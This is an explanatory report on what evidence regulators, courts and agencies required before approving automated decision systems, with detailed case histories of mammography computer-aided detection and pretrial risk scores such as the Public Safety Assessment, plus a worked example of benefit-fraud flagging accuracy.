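# What evidence institutions required before approving automated decision systems, and what that predicts for AI agents

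## Kinds of approval and kinds of evidence

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a trade, or produces a score or recommendation that influences one. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as a statutory formula for a weekly benefit. Others use statistical models fitted to past cases to estimate how likely it is that a defendant will miss a court date or that a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. Courts, welfare agencies, border services, financial firms and hospitals have used such software for decades, usually after someone with the power to refuse had approved it. An "approving body" is anyone who can stop a system from being used, whether a regulator, a court, a minister, an agency head or a firm's own risk officer.

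Institutions in different fields required very different evidence before approving automated decision systems. Those differences matter again now that institutions have begun to consider approving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps and take actions themselves.

### The forms that approval takes

The most familiar form of approval is a regulator's licence. A firm submits evidence, which it has usually gathered itself, to a public body whose staff examine it and can refuse permission to sell or use the product. Medical devices in the United States need such permission, but the standard depends on the route. A common route, 510(k) clearance, requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

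Under self-certification, the firm or agency that uses a system tests it and attests that it complies with a rule. Regulators decide what the tests must cover and may inspect the records later, but no outsider has to approve the system before launch. Financial regulators have relied on this arrangement for trading algorithms. Its weakness is that developers are poor judges of their own work. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and advises medical device manufacturers to use an independent reviewer, or at least employees who had no part in the design.

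A public agency often needs no outside permission to use an automated decision system. A minister or department head approves it on advice from lawyers, programme managers and IT staff. Some governments now require an impact assessment first, but much of the guidance on what to check is voluntary. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) contains a long checklist for federal agencies, none of it mandatory.

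Sometimes the decision that counts is about money. In 2019, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) piloted a risk score with 16 local councils for Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. Based on the results, the department agreed to pay for up to 200,000 case reviews across the country, according to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020). It budgeted £21.43 per review, which covered staff time, debt collection and appeals but not the claimant's time.

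The newest kind of approval is a temporary waiver of the law. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can change or suspend a state rule for one company for a limited period, if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The initial term may not exceed 12 months, and the office can grant up to two 12-month extensions. Officials say that a waiver agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the product, but it functions as an approval because it lets the product reach the public. Much of the evidence arrives during use instead of before it.

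### Testing software and testing a decision

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, but approving bodies have often confused the two. In FDA's terms, verification establishes that software meets its specification, while validation establishes that the specification fits users' needs and the intended use. A functional test is a form of verification. For example, staff might enter a few hundred invented benefit claims and confirm that the program pays the amount the specification requires on each.

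A program can pass every such test and still make wrong decisions about people. Suppose the specification treats any mismatch between two government databases as an overpayment. Even if the software detects mismatches perfectly, it will assign a false debt to every claimant whose employer entered the wrong date. The FDA warned device makers that testing alone usually does not establish that software is fit for its intended use.

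A decision also depends on things outside the code, such as what an official does with a score and whether the model predicts what the decision is about. Arrest records, for example, are an imperfect measure of crime. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) examines these problems in pretrial release and child welfare screening. It applies the concept of validity from the social sciences to the question of whether an agency should build or deploy an algorithm at all.

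### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence of legal authority has to cover both the decision and its automation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to identify the law behind each, and to label every rule in the software with the section of the Act it comes from so that a lawyer can compare the two. Words such as "may" in a statute usually give an official discretion, and guidance from the state of New South Wales (NSW) tells agencies to assume that discretionary decisions can never be fully automated. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* also recommends that the lawyers who audit the code not be the ones who helped design it. These checks don't show whether the system's decisions are accurate.

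Retrospective validation measures a system's accuracy on past cases whose outcomes are already known. It is quick and cheap because the records already exist. Researchers often summarize the result in a single number such as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. But the result depends on how the records were collected. *A Cautionary Tail* (2018) describes a model built to find rats in Washington, D.C., from calls to 311, the line residents use to request city services. The model predicted the outcomes of new 311 requests well, but in a field assessment it did not predict inspection results well. Complaints depend on who calls as well as where the rats are. Welfare records have a similar gap because an agency knows only about the overpayments it looked for.

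A prospective study avoids part of this problem by measuring performance on new cases under a plan the researchers fix in advance. Local validation checks accuracy on the population where the system will operate, because that population may not resemble the one its developers used.

Neither is certain to show what happens when people use the software, such as when claimants misread questions or officials defer to scores. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore recommends trials with a broad range of real users, frontline staff and outside organisations, some of whom should supply scenarios that test the system's limits. The official's review of the output also needs testing. The NSW Ombudsman lists what an official needs in order to make a real decision, including time, access to the source information and the practical ability to reject the output. An accuracy study on stored records doesn't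 involve officials, so it cannot show whether they have these.

Any accuracy figure also needs a baseline, which is how well the existing process performs on the same measure. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) urges departments to document that process before the new system arrives, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. A common shortcut is to compare the software's outputs with human decisions, but this only measures agreement. If caseworkers err in a fifth of cases, software that copies them perfectly will make the same errors.

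Outcome evidence is the most informative kind, because it shows whether people fare better or worse when the system is in use. It usually requires a randomised trial or a comparison group. Such trials are easier to run for software than for most public programmes, since an agency can randomise which offices get access, or when. Where a system uses a score with a cut-off, evaluators can compare people just above it with people just below, who are otherwise much alike. Even so, the UK government noted at the end of 2024 that there had been few impact evaluations of AI in public services. These evaluations take time, and the software may change before the results are in.

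An average error rate can hide who bears the errors. A missed overpayment costs the treasury money, while a false accusation harms a claimant, who may not be able to contest it easily. To show who is affected, evaluators need to count the two kinds of error separately and use samples large enough to give reliable figures for each affected group.

An approving body can also require safeguards in case the other evidence is wrong. In a staged rollout, a system gains autonomy in steps, each conditional on results from the last. Clinical products under the Utah office's agreements typically start with a clinician reviewing each output, and must reach a set rate of agreement with the reviewers before the checks are reduced. For agencies that decide thousands of cases a day, the Commonwealth Ombudsman wants a remediation plan in place before launch, with options ranging from suspending decisions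 to waiving their effects on a large scale.

Monitoring after launch catches defects that earlier tests missed and defects that later changes introduced. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the software's initial release introduced the defect. This finding supports change control, the rules on which changes need new testing or a new approval. If staff monitor only the cases that the system flags, they never learn which cases it missed. The NSW Ombudsman's remedy is to regularly hold back a random sample of cases for people to decide without the system.

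### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them, or 2,000, receive too much. A vendor offers software that catches 90% of the overpaid claimants and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 1,800 people and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 4,900 of the other 98,000, so about 27% of its 6,700 flags are correct.

This share is the positive predictive value. It depends on how common the problem is as well as on the software:

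positive predictive value = (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

If 20% of claimants were overpaid, 82% of the same software's flags would be correct. At 2%, the vendor would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 1.8% for even half the flags to be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. At that rate of overpayment, the software classifies 94.9% of claimants correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

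Whether 27% is acceptable depends on what happens after the software flags a claimant. If a caseworker reviews each flagged file, they will find an overpayment about 13 times as often as they would by checking claimants at random, which would find one 2 times in 100. If each flag triggers a debt notice, nearly three in four notices will go to people who owe nothing.

| Evidence | Would it have revealed the 27% before launch? |
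|---|---|
| Legal authority | No, though a lawyer could say whether a flag alone can justify a debt notice. |
| Functional tests | No. The software applies its threshold exactly as the specification requires. |
| Retrospective validation | Only if the analysts allow for the 2% rate. In a test sample with equal numbers of overpaid and correctly paid claimants, 95% of flags would be right. |
| Performance with real users | Yes, if caseworkers investigate real flags; no, if they only try out the screens on invented claims. |
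| Prospective study | Yes. Full reviews of 300 randomly chosen flags would give the figure to within about five percentage points. |
| Comparison with the baseline | Yes, if the agency counts how often its present reviews find an overpayment and demands the same count for the software. |
| Outcome evidence | Yes, if a trial comes before the full launch and records what each review found. |
| Who bears the errors | Yes. The count is 4,900 people wrongly flagged against 200 overpayments missed. |
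| Limits that stop a failing system | No, but a rule that halts the system when most flags prove wrong would cut the harm short. |
| Monitoring | No. It would reveal the figure only after launch. |

The vendor can supply only two of the three numbers required for the calculation. The agency has to find the third, the overpayment rate, by fully checking a random sample of claims.

A pilot can mislead even when it measures the right thing. When councils tested the Housing Benefit score in 2019, reviews changed the award in 64% of high-risk cases and 22% of medium-risk ones. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports a lower rate in national use. In three years of official data obtained by the group, only about one in three reviewed claimants was receiving the wrong amount. The group estimated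 that needless checks cost about £4.4 million. It is unclear why the rate fell. The pilot's high-risk group may have been narrower than the national one, or early reviews may have corrected the worst cases and left fewer to find.

The pilot also did not show whether risk scores picked cases better than councils' existing indicators, because DWP compared high-risk cases with medium-risk ones and not with those the councils would have picked. In a separate exercise, councils had used a much cruder method, reviewing self-employed claimants whose declared earnings had stayed the same for over a year, and 75% of those reviews changed the award. The comparison is rough because self-employed incomes vary so much, but a budget-holder could have asked for this kind of figure.

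### The order of the cases

Failures leave more documents than successes, so the surviving record is better evidence of how approvals go wrong than of how often they do. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) traced 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Of the 31 that stopped after going into use, 17 had drawn critical or investigative media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge, all of which produce documents. A system that works and attracts no attention may leave almost none, and the researchers struggled even to learn where systems were operating.

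The fields appear in order of their first major decision of this kind, and each account runs to the end of 2026. They are mammography software (1998), pretrial risk scores (2003), trading algorithms (2010), welfare and unemployment systems (2013), visa and border systems (2014), other medical AI (2018), government-wide rules (2019) and AI agents (2025).

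## Mammography software from 1998: approval first, outcome studies later

The FDA gave the first of these approvals in June 1998, when it allowed R2 Technology to sell software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Radiologists call this computer-aided detection, or CAD. The FDA reviewed the product under the most demanding of its three routes to market, but the evidence it cited did not include patient outcomes.

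### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). A class III device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that this particular device is safe and effective. That evidence can be anything from a randomised trial to a study in which radiologists reread old X-rays.

Class II devices generally go through 510(k) clearance instead, in which the manufacturer compares its product with a "predicate", the older device it claims to match. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The manufacturer can sometimes avoid a clinical study, because it only has to show that its device works about as well as the predicate, without proving again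 that devices of this kind help patients. For imaging software, a test on stored scans may be enough. The weakness is that the predicate may also have reached the market without a rigorous clinical study. The new device then lacks that evidence too, and can still become the predicate for the next one.

De Novo classification is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The manufacturer must show that the FDA's general rules, plus any special controls for the new type of device, are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. Whether this requires a clinical study depends on the device's risk. Later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate, which saves them much of the work the first manufacturer did.

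### What the FDA saw in 1998

R2 applied for premarket approval of its ImageChecker M1000 in December 1997 and received it just over six months later, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. The machine scanned mammogram films and displayed marks on a monitor. Radiologists were supposed to read the films unaided first, then check the marked areas for anything they had overlooked. They still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

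R2 had a commercial reason to prefer the harder route. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), the company hoped that its rivals would have to take the same route and that some could not afford it.

The FDA (1998) cited the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms when it announced the approval. It said the device had helped radiologists detect almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80.

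One of the studies behind the approval, *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne 2000), examined 1,083 mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis. For 427 of them, researchers also obtained the same woman's previous mammogram. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of these earlier films showed enough to justify a recall. ImageChecker correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%. The researchers also tracked 14 radiologists before and after the software was introduced, and their recall rate did not rise (8.3% before, 7.6% after).

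The study therefore measured whether the software could mark missed cancers and whether radiologists called back more women. It did not measure whether a radiologist who saw a mark on a missed cancer would act on it. The FDA's figure of 88 may assume that radiologists always would. The agency estimated that radiologists missed 20 cancers in 100 and simply overlooked about half of those. If the software marks eight of the ten overlooked cancers and radiologists act on all eight marks, they find 88 cancers instead of 80.

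R2 used a larger number in its marketing. In 2001 it said that ImageChecker could lead to early detection of up to 20,500 more cancers for every 100,000 that screening already found, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001). That is close to the ratio of 89 to 427, in which every correct mark is counted as a cancer caught.

The FDA's outside advisers had endorsed the product unanimously, according to the Gray Sheet headline *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. But Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist." The system's list price was $179,500.

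The FDA looked more carefully at whether radiologists would act on the software's marks when it approved a competitor, Second Look, in January 2002. The agency's summary of the evidence appears in *SECOND LOOK (TM)*, a page by the medical software consultancy Innolitics. The manufacturer had found 177 missed cancers that at least one of three panel radiologists would have investigated, and its software marked about 63% of them. It used the panel's votes to estimate how many marks would have led to action. If two of the three radiologists had picked out a cancer unaided, for example, it assumed a two-thirds chance that a radiologist would act on the mark. It calculated that Second Look would cut missed cancers by at least 26%. The assumption was cautious, but the manufacturer still relied on it instead of observing radiologists using the marks.

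A second study of Second Look did involve radiologists at work. Ten of them read 3,946 new mammograms, first without the software and then with it, and the second reading led them to recommend further investigation for 20 more women. The study was meant to show that this number would be small, not to find out how many of those women had cancer. The same radiologists had investigated 13.3% of cases in the months before the study but 16.6% during it, even before they looked at the software's marks, so taking part in the study may have changed their behaviour more than the software did.

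Manufacturers also kept changing their products. The FDA approved a design change to ImageChecker in January 1999 and accepted a protocol for a post-approval study the following month, according to beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, a copy of the agency's device records. Diagnostic Imaging reported that R2 tested an upgraded version on data from the trials behind the 1998 approval.

### Medicare pays, and clinics buy

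FDA approval alone did not lead to widespread use of CAD. By 2001, radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid over $20.

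The decision to pay clinics for using CAD did more to spread it than the FDA's approval did, and it came before any large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. Clinics that earned a fee for each use had little reason to ask whether the software worked.

### Screening with and without the software

The first large study of everyday use appeared in 2007. Researchers in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded group that links mammogram records to cancer registries, studied 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven began using ImageChecker during that period, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

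Radiologists at those seven facilities called back 10.1% of women before getting the software and 13.2% afterwards. The biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers they found hardly changed. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it found. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch, rose from 80.4% to 84.0% at the seven facilities. But only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers calculated that a reliable answer would require about 750,000 mammograms.

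Lehman and colleagues came close to that number, analysing 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. They found that the software did not improve any measure of accuracy.

| Measure | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities after CAD | Lehman and colleagues: without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
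| Specificity (share of women without cancer given the all-clear) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women called back | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

The decreases in specificity and the extra recalls at the seven facilities were statistically significant, but none of the differences in the last two columns were. Unlike the earlier radiologists, the later ones did not call back more women, perhaps because they had learned to ignore most of the software's marks.

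### Why finding missed cancers was not enough

Cancer is rare in screening, and CAD marked many things that were not cancer. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth. Radiologists would then find about one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened, but they would have to pick out the one useful mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

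Test sets understate the number of false alarms for each extra cancer found, because they contain so many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later proved to have cancer. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and their recall rate for the other women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. That is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If the same rates held for 2,000 women of whom ten had cancer, radiologists using CAD would find about one more cancer and recall about 140 more women without cancer.

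A missing mark can also mislead radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag visible tumours without calcium deposits when the software had not marked them. In their own data, 107 radiologists had read some mammograms with CAD and others without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. The researchers urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis, but some radiologists may have relied on the software to find what they would otherwise have looked for themselves.

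CAD was good at spotting specks of calcium, which often indicate ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Lehman and colleagues found more of these cases with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, against 0.9 without it) but no more invasive cancers. Some cases become invasive, so earlier treatment helps some of these women, but others have surgery for something that would not have harmed them.

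### Were the studies fair to the software?

Supporters of CAD had reasonable objections to the 2007 results. Facilities that bought the software might have differed from those that didn't. Radiologists were still learning to use it. The results also came from film mammograms, which clinics were about to abandon, and R2 had since updated the program.

The before-and-after comparison answers much of the first objection, since the patients and radiologists at the seven facilities changed little. Lehman and colleagues addressed most of the other objections. They used only digital mammograms, and their results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. They removed differences in skill by comparing the same radiologists with and without the software. They could not rule out that radiologists had used CAD more often for difficult cases. That would have required a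 randomised trial.

Another objection is that comparing sensitivity could understate the benefit of CAD. Researchers can count only the cancers that come to light, in these studies within about a year of screening. Suppose radiologists find 80 of the 100 cancers that come to light in that time. If CAD helps them find five more that would otherwise have stayed hidden beyond that year, they have found 85 out of 105, and sensitivity rises only from 80% to 81%.

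In that case the number of cancers found per 1,000 women should still have risen, but it didn't rise noticeably in either study. This measure is flawed too, because an increase may be temporary. At some clinics, detection surged when they introduced CAD and then returned to its old level as the same women came back for screening, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD's role in breast screening shifts from quantity to quality* (2005). Once radiologists have found the cancers they previously missed, only new ones are left to find.

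Counting interval cancers, which women discover after a clear mammogram and before their next screening, avoids both problems. If CAD helped radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer of them. Lehman and colleagues counted 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that CAD had a hidden benefit.

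### An easier route in the United States

After these studies, the FDA relaxed its requirements. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved mammography CAD from class III to class II, which opened the 510(k) route to new products. One reason was the safety record. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, there had been three recalls since 1998, none in the most serious category, and one report of a device problem. Such reports are useful for detecting broken machines but a poor way to learn about needless biopsies or overlooked tumours, because a radiologist who makes either mistake has no particular reason to blame the software.

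The new rules are stricter in one respect than those R2 faced. The special controls, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, require manufacturers to show that radiologists perform better with the device and to test it on enough cases from important groups of patients. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reported that when the FDA proposed the change, it argued that such studies could reduce the risk of false results. The studies measure how the device's marks affect radiologists' decisions, but manufacturers can run them on test sets and don't have to show that patients benefit.

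### The Swedish trial

In April 2021, researchers in Sweden began the kind of trial that CAD had lacked in the United States, using a newer generation of software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first estimated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

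The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over two years. Because the AI group would get fewer human readings, the researchers first wanted to know whether screening had become worse. They decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the control group.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000), and the control group had 93 among 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presented the 12% as an established reduction.

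The evidence for better detection was stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, not carcinoma in situ, the reverse of the pattern with the older software. In an earlier analysis of the trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

That gain warrants some caution because radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that the control group's radiologists will find at the next screening, in which case the women in the AI group were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm. Later rounds of screening should help distinguish these cases, but the trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die with AI-supported screening.

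The FDA cleared Transpara for sale in November 2018, more than seven years before these results. US clinics can't assume the same benefits, because the trial involved one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it compared AI with two human readers. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so software that decides which women need a second reader would have no second reading to eliminate.

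## Pretrial risk scores from 2003: accuracy studies and their limits

No regulator licenses the risk scores that American courts use when deciding who stays in jail before trial. The court or county that wants a score also decides how much evidence is enough. In the best-documented cases, officials accepted accuracy studies from other parts of the country, and the scores were not tested on local defendants until years after launch. Very few officials asked whether judges made better decisions with the score than without it.

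### From a criminal record to a recommendation

A person usually appears in court within a day or two of being arrested. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular phone calls, or require cash bail, a deposit the defendant gets back if they attend court. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends.

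The Vera Institute of Justice, a reform group in New York, developed the first pretrial risk instrument, according to Policy Research Associates, a consultancy. In 2003, Virginia completed one of the first instruments meant for a whole state. Marie VanNostrand developed it from the records of about 2,000 defendants. Ten years later, fewer than 10% of US courts used data-driven assessments, according to Arnold Ventures (2013), a philanthropic foundation that wanted more courts to use them.

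The foundation hired VanNostrand and another researcher, Christopher Lowenkamp, to create a tool that any court in the country could use. They gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but used only about 750,000, according to Stanford Law School (2019). They dropped the rest for various reasons, including incomplete records and defendants who had stayed in jail. They tested hundreds of possible factors and kept nine. The result was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Researchers then checked it on another 500,000 cases from a different mix of jurisdictions, according to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). (APPR, or Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is a project that helps courts adopt the tool.)

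This unusually large retrospective validation showed that the nine factors predicted outcomes across many courts taken together. It could not establish how well they would work in any one court or how judges would use the scores.

The PSA needs no interview, because staff can find every factor in court and police records. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for rearrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, set out the points:

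| Factor | Missed court | Rearrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier convictions | 1 for any | 1 for a misdemeanour, 1 for a felony | 1 for any |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
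| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. She has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction that did not lead to jail, and one missed court date last year. She gets four points for risk of missing court, which convert to a score of 4, and seven points for risk of rearrest, which convert to a score of 5. She has two of the four points required for the violence flag.

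Scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each court or county writes its own table for turning them into a recommendation. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the table uses both scores to recommend how closely to monitor a released defendant, from no contact to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the table recommended either release on a signature or cash bail. The same defendant could receive different recommendations in the two counties, and judges in both could ignore them.

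### AUC and calibration

The AUC measures only how well a score ranks people. Suppose a court releases five defendants. Two with scores of 5 and 2 miss court, and three with scores of 1, 2 and 4 attend. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who attended gives six pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the defendant who missed court had the higher score, with ties counting as half. The defendant with the 5 scored higher than all three who attended. The other defendant who missed court scored higher than one of them, tied with another and scored lower than the third. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75.

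A tool is well calibrated if defendants are rearrested at the rates it predicts, so that about 30% of those given a 30% risk have a new arrest. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If police made half as many arrests, evenly across all defendants, the AUC, which measures ranking, would hardly change, but the predicted risks would be twice the actual rates.

The PSA does not give a percentage, so the nearest equivalent check is whether a given score corresponds to the same failure rate in different places and for different groups. Four local studies allow this comparison: Lovins and Magnuson's study of Multnomah County; *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020); *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025); and *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson,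 Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), which covers two judicial districts in New Mexico.

| | McLean County | New Mexico districts | Pennington County | Multnomah County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | January 2016 | 2020 or later | 2018 | June 2023 |
| Local validation | November 2020 | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| AUC, missed court | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| AUC, rearrest | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
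| AUC, violence flag | 0.61 | 0.58 | not tested | 0.52 |
| Rearrest rate at score 1 | 4% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| Rearrest rate at score 6 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 32% |

Researchers in this field expect modest accuracy. Zottola and colleagues call an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and anything higher "excellent", and Lovins and Magnuson note that few criminal justice tools exceed 0.70. Radiologists working without software in the 2007 mammography study reached 0.919, although spotting a tumour on an image is a different task from predicting what someone will do over several months.

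The bottom rows show that the same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different places. A rearrest score of 6 went with a 30% rate in McLean County and a 50% rate in Pennington County. Some of the variation between counties comes from measurement. For example, Multnomah County counted only arrests that led to a jail booking, and the researchers in McLean County could not get statewide arrest records. Even so, a judge who moved between McLean and Pennington would be wrong to assume that a 6 meant the same thing in both.

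The violence flag is the weakest part of the tool. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, compared with 5.8% of the others. In the New Mexico districts, the figures were 12.7% and 4.7%. Flagged defendants were a riskier group, but nearly nine in ten of them had no such arrest.

### Adoption first, local validation later

The delays in the table ranged from two and a half years to more than six. New Mexico began using the PSA in June 2017 in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque. The first validation there came in 2021, about a year after other districts began adopting the tool. By December 2025, 12 of the state's 13 districts were using it. Researchers had enough reliable data by then to test it in only two of the six districts that had joined after Bernalillo by mid-2023.

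Most of this delay was normal practice. Zottola and colleagues cite guidance that recommends validating a score locally within the first several years of use and about every five years after that. A court that follows the guidance can use the score on thousands of people before anyone checks it against local results.

Before launch, the questions were mostly practical. APPR tells courts they need access to criminal history data, technology to automate scoring, and enough staff to train everyone involved. Multnomah County already had a tool adapted from Virginia's, but it required jail staff to interview each defendant, and they could not interview enough people. Judges wanted scores for as many defendants as possible, and the county chose the PSA because it needed only records.

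Cost was another obstacle to local validation. Liz Hassett, who managed Pennington County's work on the project, told Policy Research Associates (2024) that any place adopting such a tool should validate it for its own community. But she said it would have been very costly and difficult for the county to find a university or research lab to do so. A grant from the MacArthur Foundation paid for the study five years after launch.

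A court can validate a tool before using it. Researchers in Pierce County, Washington, calculated the PSA scores that people booked into jail in 2017 and 2018 would have received, then compared the scores with who was rearrested or missed court. APPR's *PSA Research* reports an AUC of 0.61 for rearrest and a lower one for missed court. Because of the lower AUC, the researchers recommended checking the missed-court score again if the county adopted the PSA. Other counties could have run the same test, since the PSA uses only records that courts and police already keep.

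Such a test might have caught a problem in Pennington County, where jail staff and judges had been using the missed-court score in release decisions since 2018. Native American people make up about 10% of the county's population and about half of its jail population. Among white defendants, the share who missed court rose with the score, as it should, from 16% at a score of 1 to 47% at a score of 6. Among Native American defendants, it fell from 57% to 40%. The AUC was 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48 for Native American defendants, slightly worse than guessing. Zottola and colleagues advised the county not to use the score to set release conditions.

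The county's records may have exaggerated the problem. Staff recorded only the first failure in each case, so if police rearrested a defendant who would later have missed a hearing, the file showed only the rearrest. That would weaken the link between the score and missed hearings, especially in a group with a high rearrest rate, and it may explain part of the reversal. The researchers also had no data on how long each person had been out of jail.

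Multnomah County was more careful with the violence flag than with the rest of the tool. Other places had found the flag unreliable, so the county calculated it for every defendant but left it out of the reports that judges saw. When the validation produced an AUC of 0.52 for the flag, close to chance, the county did not have to remove it from those reports.

All four studies left out many people. Researchers can observe missed hearings and new arrests only among released defendants, and they often lack usable records for them too. The New Mexico researchers kept 10,872 of 53,268 cases, partly because some jails' release logs were handwritten or missing. They also had no race or ethnicity data for 65% of the defendants they kept, so they could not test for racial differences. Pennington County's study kept 4,570 of 20,326 cases, and Multnomah County's kept 7,077 of 34,920 assessments.

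This selection can make a good tool look bad. Greiner and colleagues explain that if judges respond to high scores by jailing the most worrying defendants, the defendants left in the data are safer, so high scores will seem to overstate the risk. The problem gets worse the more judges rely on the tool, which is another reason to test it before launch.

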